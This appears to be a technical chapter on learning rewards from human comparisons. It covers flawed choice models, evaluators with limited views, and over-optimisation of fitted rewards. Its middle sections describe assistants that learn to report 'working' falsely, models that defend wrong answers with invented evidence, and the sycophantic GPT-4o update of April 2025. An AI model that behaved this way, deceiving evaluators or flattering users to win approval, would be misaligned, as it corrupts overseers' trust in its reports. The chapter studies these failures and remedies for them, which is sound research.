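A person's choices depend on what they want, what they believe, what they can see and how closely they look. A reward model is meant to represent only what they want, so the choice model has to account for the rest. Any influence it leaves out is mistaken for a preference and included in the learned reward. For example, a tired evaluator who picks the shorter of two reports looks like someone who values brevity, and more comparisons made while tired strengthen that mistaken inference.

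### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a person's behaviour alone isn't enough to separate their reward from their irrationality. Their "planner" is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all of a person's skills and biases. A planner *p* and a reward R fit a policy π if *p*(R) = π. Any reward can be paired with a planner to fit π, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is.

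Take an evaluator who always picks the report "working" over the report "broken". Each row of the table explains her choices.

| Her reward | Her planner |
| --- | --- |
| **A working program** | Sensible, but a little too trusting of reports |
| **A broken program** | The reverse of sensible, so she picks what she should avoid |
| **Nothing** | Ignores the reward and picks "working" |
| **1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else** | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
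| **−1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else** | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All five explanations predict the same choices in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help. An assistant meant to help her has to identify the right one, because it should repair programs if she wants them to work and break them if she doesn't. Without further assumptions, every policy the assistant could follow has at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits her behaviour.

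Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. We can compute π from any pair that fits it by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The last three pairs in the table take only a few lines of code to build from π, so they are among the simplest. The pair in which she wants a broken program differs from the sensible pair only by two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible pair.

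Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is much more complex than π, because it has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Deciding which choices are mistakes also takes information that isn't in the behaviour. People disagree about this even in the Allais choices, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The claim that the sensible pair is much more complex is a conjecture, but even if it is false, simplicity doesn't rule out the reversed pair.

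One objection is that simplicity depends on the programming language, since we could invent one in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their result to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, have short programs. Another objection is that many biases may be efficient ways of using a limited brain, from which we could infer what the planner looks like. They answer that working this out seems extremely difficult and requires assuming that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

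Yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. For instance, we don't usually infer from someone's failure that they wanted to fail. Their result therefore still allows rewards to be learned from behaviour, if the designer supplies some assumptions of this kind. The Bradley–Terry model makes a strong one, that people choose the better option more often than not and that their errors follow a particular pattern.

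### Small errors in the choice model

Skalse and Abate show that in inverse reinforcement learning, small errors in the assumed link between rewards and behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

A small calculation shows how this can happen with comparisons. Option B is 4 units better than C, and option A is 10 units better than C. Evaluators follow the Bradley–Terry model, except that they answer at random 1% of the time. They choose B over C 97.7% of the time instead of 98.2%, and A over C 99.5% of the time instead of nearly 100%. An engineer who fits these choices without allowing for random answers estimates the following gaps between the options.

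| | B above C | A above C | An even chance of A or C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **True utilities** | 4 | 10 | 5 above C |
| **Fitted reward** | 3.8 | 5.3 | 2.6 above C |

The evaluators' utilities favour the gamble over B, but the fitted reward favours B. Log-odds change very quickly near 0% and 100%, so a shift of half a percentage point in the choices nearly halves the larger gap. Assuming too much randomness also distorts the fit. If the engineer assumes that 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues did, the model can't predict a choice rate above 95%, so an observed rate of 99.5% pushes the fitted gap up without limit.

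Comparing A directly with B would reveal the problem, because those choices would imply a gap of 4.9, whereas the fitted scores imply one of 1.5. The comparison wouldn't reveal the cause, which could be inattention, disagreement between evaluators or a different kind of noise.

### What people judge in a clip

A choice model can also be wrong about what people are judging. When Christiano and colleagues fitted rewards to people's choices between video clips, they assumed that evaluators compare the total reward in each clip. But a person judging clips of a chess game would surely consider who is likely to win from the final position, even if only winning carries a reward.

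Two alternatives use the value V of a state, which is the expected sum of rewards from that state onwards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

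where V assumes that the agent behaves as well as possible. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return,

sum of rewards + V(end),

where V is whatever the evaluator expects to happen next, rightly or wrongly.

In the next table, every step costs the assistant 1 until it finishes a repair.

| Clip | Steps still needed, before and after | Sum of rewards | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
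| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A: two useful steps** | 5, then 3 | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| **B: two steps of waiting** | 5, then 5 | −2 | 2 | −7 |
| **C: two useful steps on a harder repair** | 10, then 8 | −2 | 0 | −10 |

If people judge by the sum of rewards, they are indifferent among all three clips. If they judge by regret, they choose A over B 88% of the time, but are indifferent between A and C because the assistant makes no mistakes in either. If they judge by bootstrapped return, they also choose A over B 88% of the time, but almost always prefer A to C.

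Regret also separates good decisions from good luck when actions have uncertain results. The general version removes the effect of chance, so someone who judges by regret would mark down an agent for buying a lottery ticket even if the ticket won. People can probably judge by either regret or results, and Knox and colleagues suspect that training or interface design could influence which they use.

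Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to find the best policies. They also show that comparisons based on summed reward can fail, even when the choice model is right. For example, comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish a penalty of 1 per step from a bonus of 1, but an agent that receives the bonus will avoid finishing its task.

To see which account fits people better, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game. A van moved around a grid of 100 squares, earning $50 for reaching its destination, losing $50 for hitting a sheep, and losing smaller amounts with each move. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

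They then tested each account on choices it hadn't been fitted to. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret therefore gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 57%, while summed reward gave them 54%. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

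Using regret improved prediction modestly but made more difference to the policies. When there were few comparisons, reward functions fitted with regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with summed reward, although both methods succeeded with large datasets. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward method, which did worse than random driving without them.

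The regret model assumes that evaluators know what good behaviour looks like. The study suited the model in this respect, because the participants had just learned the rules and rewards of the game. But developers often want AI systems to help with tasks where people don't know what good behaviour looks like.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Mistaken beliefs can distort a reward fitted with either of the other two accounts. Suppose an evaluator wrongly thinks that an automatic repair runs in the background during waiting, so that only one step remains after clip B. She expects a total of −3 from B and −5 from A, and chooses B 88% of the time. An engineer who assumes summed reward will conclude that she gives each step of waiting a reward 1 higher than that of a useful step. An engineer who assumes regret, and knows that waiting achieves nothing, will also have to give waiting its own reward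 to explain why she approves of it.

With bootstrapped return, the engineer fits a reward *r* and a value function V together. Comparisons between clips that end in the same state reveal *r*, because V adds the same amount to both. Comparisons between clips that end in different states then reveal V. Her hopes about the background repair go into V, and *r* is still −1 for each step of waiting.

Marklund and Van Roy's alignment theorem shows when this separation works. It rests on two axioms:

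- Reward representation: some reward function represents the person's preferences between lotteries over endless futures.
- Alignment: the person has one picture of how an agent will behave and how the world will respond. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it.

The picture may be wrong, but a clip's final state must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Given these axioms, some reward *r* and value function V together represent the person's preferences between clips. In any such pair, *r* also represents the person's preferences between endless futures.

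We can see why from one pair of fitted reward and V that always works. Let *r̄* be the average reward per step in the future the person imagines. The fitted reward is *r* − *r̄*, and V is the expected total of *r* − *r̄* after the clip. The imagined future affects the fitted reward only by subtracting the same constant, *r̄*, from every step. This doesn't change the ranking of endless futures, so the person's mistaken beliefs do no harm.

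Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach a corner of a 25-square grid. One knew that walls stopped the robot, while the other thought it could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons, a lot for such a small grid, to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale where rewards ran from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, especially when the person's expectations about the future strongly affected their choices.

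The next table shows whether unlimited comparisons lead to a reward that matches the person's preferences, assuming the engineer knows how the environment works.

| What the person judges | Engineer assumes summed reward | Engineer assumes regret | Engineer assumes bootstrapped return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Summed reward** | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| **Regret** | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
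| **Bootstrapped return** | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption of the three, partly because it includes summed reward as the special case in which V is 0 everywhere. But the theorem covers only beliefs about what happens after a clip. It assumes the person sees every state within the clip, which isn't true of someone who reads a report on a program with a hidden fault.

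### An evaluator who sees only the report

In the repair example, let the evaluator see only the assistant's report. She thinks any report has a 90% chance of being true. To her, the report "working" is worth

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7,

and the report "broken" is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1.

If she compares reports on separate repairs and follows the Bradley–Terry model, she picks "working" σ(1.6) = 83% of the time. The fitted gap is therefore 1.6, so we can score "broken" as 0 and "working" as 1.6.

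Repairs actually succeed 60% of the time, and the assistant knows whether each one has.

| Policy | Expected utility | Expected fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Report honestly** | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 | 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96 |
| **Always report "working"** | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8 | 1.6 |

The fitted reward includes the evaluator's trust in the reports, so training on it favours the assistant that always claims success, although she would prefer the honest one. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the reward model already predicts her choices perfectly.

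Moderate scepticism wouldn't fix this. If she discovered that only 60% of "working" reports were true, such a report would still be worth 1.8 to her, more than the 1.1 for "broken". The fitted reward would keep favouring "working" reports until she thought almost two-thirds of them were false.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, develop a general theory of such cases. In their choice model, an evaluator who makes observations *o* has a belief B(*s* | *o*) about which trajectory *s* produced them. She scores the observations by the average return under this belief,

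Σ B(*s* | *o*) · G(*s*), summed over all trajectories *s*,

where G is the true return. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to the scores. If each trajectory always produces the same observations, an engineer who ignores her limited view will recover these scores instead of the true returns, however much data they have.

Lang and colleagues measure how much the evaluator overestimates and underestimates the return under each policy. With the honest assistant, she overestimates by 0.04 on average, because she values "broken" at 1.1 when it is worth 1. With the assistant that always claims success, she scores failures at 2.7 when they are worth 0, and her average overestimate rises to 1.08. They call this deceptive inflation, meaning that, compared with a reference policy, a policy looks better to the evaluator and makes her overestimate its results by more.

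A distrustful evaluator creates a different problem. If a successful repair is worth 3 to her, but she gives a bare "working" report only a 50% chance of being true, she values that report at 1.5. If the assistant attaches a complete test log, she believes the report, but reading the log takes away 0.5, leaving 2.5. The fitted reward therefore favours the report with the log, even though the bare report is better for her when the repair has succeeded. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which a policy makes her underestimate less but gives her a worse result. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting describing the past week's work and leaves no time to discuss the next steps.

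Their main theorem compares two policies. The first maximises the fitted return but not the true return, and the second maximises the true return but not the fitted return. If the observations are deterministic, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The theorem also applies to direct preference optimisation.

The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the assistant's exact policy and drew the right conclusions from it. She would then value "working" at 3 when the honest assistant says it and at 1.8 when the assistant that always claims success says it, so she could compare the policies correctly. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and an evaluator with that knowledge would make the comparisons largely unnecessary.

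### Answers that persuade without being correct

It is less clear whether this happens to language models in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks where researchers could check the answers but evaluators had limited time. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, a model of similar size wrote short programs.

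The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. They paid the evaluators more for correct judgements. For the questions, they tried one reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments and another fitted to general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests.

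| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Questions, judgements of similar arguments** | +6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| **Questions, general preferences** | +9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| **Programs, two easiest tests** | +14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

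Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. After training, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

These figures are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may largely explain a significant portion of the findings. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

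The theory by Lang and colleagues supports the same incentive, but doesn't predict how strongly a particular model will respond to it. In their deliberately simple simulations, an assistant installed two software packages and could hide error messages. It switched between hiding and showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

### Limited attention and evaluators who are still learning

An evaluator may also have all the relevant information in front of her and not take it in. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this by multiplying the true gap between two responses by an attention factor:

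log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β · (true gap).

Here β depends on how easily the evaluator can see the difference between the two responses, and η covers influences such as the order in which they appear. A choice rate near 50% can mean the responses are almost equally good, or that an important difference is hard to notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in reward.

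If β is the same for every pair and η is 0, limited attention only changes the scale of the reward. If attention varies between pairs, it can distort the reward in other ways. Suppose three reports, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A is long and technical, so evaluators barely follow how it differs from the others. B and C are short and nearly identical, but C has an obvious mistake.

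| Comparison | True gap | Attention factor | How often the better report wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A and B** | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| **A and C** | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| **B and C** | 1 | 2.2 | 90% |

The majority picks the better report in every pair. But when evaluators compare every pair equally often, a fitted reward ranks reports by their total win rates, and B's total of 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35 is higher than A's 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15. The reward model therefore ranks the second-best report first, even if all the evaluators share the same values.

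A better fitting method can't solve this in general, because researchers can learn only the product of attention and the true gap from the choices. Xing also shows that the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two responses is better grows with 1/β². If attention falls to a tenth of its original level, researchers need about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Votes on chatbot responses from the website Chatbot Arena contain more cyclic preferences than chance would explain, which fits this theory. But pooling votes from people with different tastes can also produce cycles, so attention may not be the cause. Xing's other case study, on judgements of images and similar perceptual tasks, is more direct. People's sensitivity to the difference between two options varied sixfold, and their response times gave information about the size of that difference beyond what a single choice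 provides. Recording how long evaluators take might therefore help distinguish a close call from a hidden difference.

Evaluators can also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn what they like by trial and error, such as a user of a film service who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices eventually falls to zero, the observer can learn which option is best by predicting that the person will repeat their latest choice. But no method can guarantee recovering the reward itself. Someone who settles on thrillers may behave the same way whether they find comedies nearly as good or can't stand them.

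The observer can learn more if the person keeps making errors of a known kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the person's reward estimates gradually become accurate, and that the person chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated reward. The observer can then recover the rewards from how often the person chose each option, provided the sum of the rewards is known. These results concern people's own actions, and evaluators who compare pairs of responses may learn differently. But treating evaluators' early choices as equally good evidence of their values as their later ones carries a similar risk.

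### What the remedies require

An engineer who knows what the evaluator believes can include those beliefs in the choice model. In simulations by Lang and colleagues, this led to the best policy in three of four cases where the ordinary method had failed. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the data still didn't determine the return.

The repair example has the same difficulty. Suppose the engineer knows that the evaluator trusts every report 90% of the time. A true "working" report might be worth 3 to her and a false one 0, but it is also possible that they are worth 2.6 and 3.6, because

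0.9 × 2.6 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 2.7.

Her choices would be the same under both sets of values if the values for "broken" were unchanged. But under the second set, a false claim of success is better than a true one, so an assistant that maximised those values would always report "working". Knowing her beliefs isn't enough to infer her values if she never sees anything that distinguishes the two outcomes.

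In some environments, the evaluator's beliefs and choices together determine the return, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the return, though the guarantee is weaker when the choices barely determine the return. The engineer also has to find out what each evaluator believes, but nobody has beliefs about every detail of a computer system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that matter to them, such as whether the program works.

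Showing evaluators the outcomes later addresses the problem more directly. If the evaluator sees both the report and how the program performed, she can compare all four cases, and the fitted reward favours honesty, provided that faults come to light. Suppose a false "working" report is exposed with probability *q*, and she continues to trust unexposed reports 90% of the time. The false report's expected score is then 2.7 × (1 − *q*), and the assistant does better by admitting a failure only if *q* is above 59%. If the lack of visible faults makes her certain that a program works, the threshold rises to 63%.

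The later evidence also has to reach the reward model, which otherwise gives a report of "working" the same score whether it is true or false. Engineers can give the model the outcome along with the report, but then they have to wait for outcomes during training. Alternatively, they can give it evidence available at the time, such as the full test log, and hope that it learns to recognise reports that turn out to be false.

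Full inspection takes a lot of work, so developers may have to combine a few careful evaluations with many quick ones. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting evaluators question the AI system about what it knows. This could reveal faults that evaluators would otherwise miss, but it requires a way to get truthful answers and to translate the system's model of the world into concepts they understand.

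## What happens when a fitted reward is optimised

A reward model can predict evaluators' choices accurately and still be a poor target to optimise. Training a policy on its scores, or picking the response with the highest score, favours responses that the model overrates. Training also moves the policy towards kinds of response that evaluators never compared, where the scores are least reliable. The score can then keep rising while the true value levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

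### Picking the best of *n* responses

The simplest way to optimise a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling. The language model generates *n* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

Suppose the assistant writes *n* versions of its report, whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two reward models score each version as its true value plus an independent error. The first model's errors are normally distributed, also with standard deviation 1. The second model is exactly right about 99% of reports, but the other 1% contain a glitch, such as an odd phrase, that adds a bonus to the score. The bonuses vary so widely that the largest one always outweighs any difference in quality.

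Given two random reports, the first model picks the better one 75% of the time and the second 99% of the time. The table shows the average result of choosing the highest-scoring report.

| Reports written | Normal errors: score | Normal errors: true value | Rare glitches: true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **10** | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| **100** | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| **1,000** | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

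With normal errors, the score overstates the true value by a factor of two, but choosing from more reports always helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If the true value V and the error X are independent and normal with mean 0, then

average true value at a given score = score · Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)].

With the second model, a set of ten reports probably contains no glitch, so the best report scores highest. A set of a thousand almost certainly contains one, and the report with the largest bonus scores highest even though its true value is only average.

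The first model's errors are light-tailed, meaning that the chance of a large error falls at least exponentially with its size. The second model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that this chance falls more slowly than any exponential, so a single extreme error can outweigh everything else. A test on random pairs barely detects such errors because they are rare, but a search through many responses finds them.

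### The 2022 scaling experiment

Measuring over-optimisation requires the true value of many responses, and human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold-standard" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model, using either best-of-*n* or PPO, and tracked the score that the gold-standard model gave the policy's responses.

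The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The curves that fitted best were

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*,

gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here α measures the early gains, and β measures how quickly they turn into losses. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, with a value of α²/4β, so halving β doubles the height of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

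Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, although its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues blame the fall mainly on the shift away from the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the comparisons, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors the true value always rises with the score.

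These experiments measure only the gap between a small reward model and a large one. They leave out any gap between the evaluators' choices and what the evaluators want. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't stop the over-optimisation.

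### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, each fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt.

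This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. The logarithm of M explained 99.0%, which was too close to tell which of the two formulas was better. For the larger models, the square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better.

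Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a simple model in which the true values of responses are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. If the policy may diverge from the starting model by at most K, the average gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2*p*M)}),

where *p* is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt. The number of comparisons matters because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of *m* normal values is on average no more than √(2 ln *m*) standard deviations above the mean. With *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. Five hundred times as much data buys 37% more improvement.

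The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The bound explains why gains run out, but not why they reverse. It also assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, whereas real reward models generalise to similar responses. The good fit is evidence that the formula works anyway, at least with a gold model and when selecting among existing responses. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested it with human preferences or by training a policy.

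### More accurate judges can train worse policies

Comparing reward models by their accuracy on fixed data can also mislead. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of short stories. Some models named the better story immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The 32-billion-parameter gold model had learned from Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of the votes in a held-out sample.

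The judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often than those that answered immediately, at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds to train policies, and each policy continually generated new pairs of stories for its judge to compare. In seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. In another experiment, a partly trained judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

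We can't conclude that written reasoning makes a worse reward. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, and the gold model also answers at once, so it may share biases with the judges that do the same. When a different language model compared stories from the best policies in two settings, it preferred those from policies trained with answer-at-once judges in only 42 of 80 cases. Policies could also lose variety and still get high gold ratings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy began with the same line.

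### Small average errors on rare responses

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that even a very small average error can allow a large loss. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on responses from the starting model. Let C be the average of π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*) over the responses of a good policy π\*, where π₀ is the starting model. C is large when the good policy relies on responses that the starting model rarely gives. For any method of choosing responses, there is a case in which it falls short of the good policy by at least

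¼ · √(C · ε²).

Suppose the true reward runs from 0 to 1 and the best response appears once in 10,000 samples. The reward model could score this response 0 when its true reward is 1, and the mistake would add only 0.0001 to the average squared error. With C = 10,000 and ε² = 0.0001, the guaranteed loss in the worst case is 0.25.

This result describes the worst case, so a particular reward model may do much better. The error ε² is measured on the starting model's responses, since developers usually collect comparisons on those. More data of the same kind lowers ε², but it covers the rare responses that matter most only slowly.

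Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-*n* can get worse once *n* is too large. Their alternative puts a heavier penalty on responses that the starting model rarely gives. The usual divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, but their penalty is based on the ratio itself, which grows much faster. With a suitable penalty, the method achieves the best guarantee possible in their framework, and generating more responses doesn't make it worse. On school mathematics problems, best-of-*n* became less accurate as *n* grew, but their method didn't.

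### When a divergence penalty fails

The usual penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, where the scores should be more reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty does not protect against errors in the scores if those errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the starting model's response scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*², for any *t* of at least 1. One response in a million then scores above 1,000, and those responses have an average score of 2,000. If a new policy produces such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 20, while its divergence from the starting model is only 0.08. If it instead produces responses that score above a million, but only once in 100,000 responses, its average score rises by the same amount with a divergence of 0.00015.

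If the extreme scores come from errors, these policies are hardly better than the starting model, because almost all their responses are the same as the ones it would give. No strength of penalty rules them out, since the divergence can be as small as we like. With light tails, a large gain in score always requires some divergence. If the scores followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, for example, raising the average by 20 would take a divergence of at least about 17.

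Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit. This result depends on independence. In one of their examples, the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right, but makes normally distributed errors with standard deviation 2 on responses within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet extremely high scores nearly always go to mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value of responses above a score threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because the mediocre responses most likely to score that highly are those at the top of the mediocre range, but the gain is bounded in either case.

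"Catastrophic Goodhart" examined two open reward models, using random text, ordinary responses and a search for text with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. If Gao and colleagues' reward models were also light-tailed, their gold scores probably fell because the reward models' errors depended on the quality of the text. Even heavy tails don't guarantee disaster, because training may find high-scoring policies other than the ones that barely diverge from the original model.

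### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes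 prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The standard tests before release looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable figures, and it released the model.

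By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

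OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed to the problem. In the experiments with gold models, the researchers could detect the decline because they had a separate standard. The user trial, by contrast, relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded, so it was a poor check on that signal.

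### Gains from moderate optimisation

Defenders of learned rewards can reply that optimisation usually raises the true value before lowering it, so developers can benefit by stopping in time. Human judgements of InstructGPT support this. Contractors preferred the finished model's responses to GPT-3's, and because they judged the responses themselves, the result didn't depend on trusting the reward model.

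Some of InstructGPT's improvement came from the imitation stage, so the contractors' preference doesn't measure the effect of optimisation alone. It is still strong evidence that the whole procedure can produce a model that people prefer. Users in the GPT-4o trial also liked the new model, which shows the limits of such evidence. A person who judges single answers may not notice a fault that becomes clear only over many conversations.

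### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to fit several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrust responses that they score differently. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They tried three ways of combining the scores, which the next table applies to two invented responses.

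| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest score | Average minus half the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 3, 3, 3, 3, 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **B** | 3.5 from every model | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The average prefers A because of one model's high score, while the two conservative rules prefer B.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and, in some experiments, reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-*n*, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% when no labels were reversed and by up to 75% when some were. Neither conservative rule showed any over-optimisation with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, but averaging the ensemble's rewards did when labels were reversed. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small divergence penalty of 0.01 stopped it without a noticeable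 loss in performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Running several large reward models takes extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty using less of both. An ensemble also can't detect an error that all its members share. If evaluators consistently reward flattery, five models fitted to their choices will probably all score it highly.

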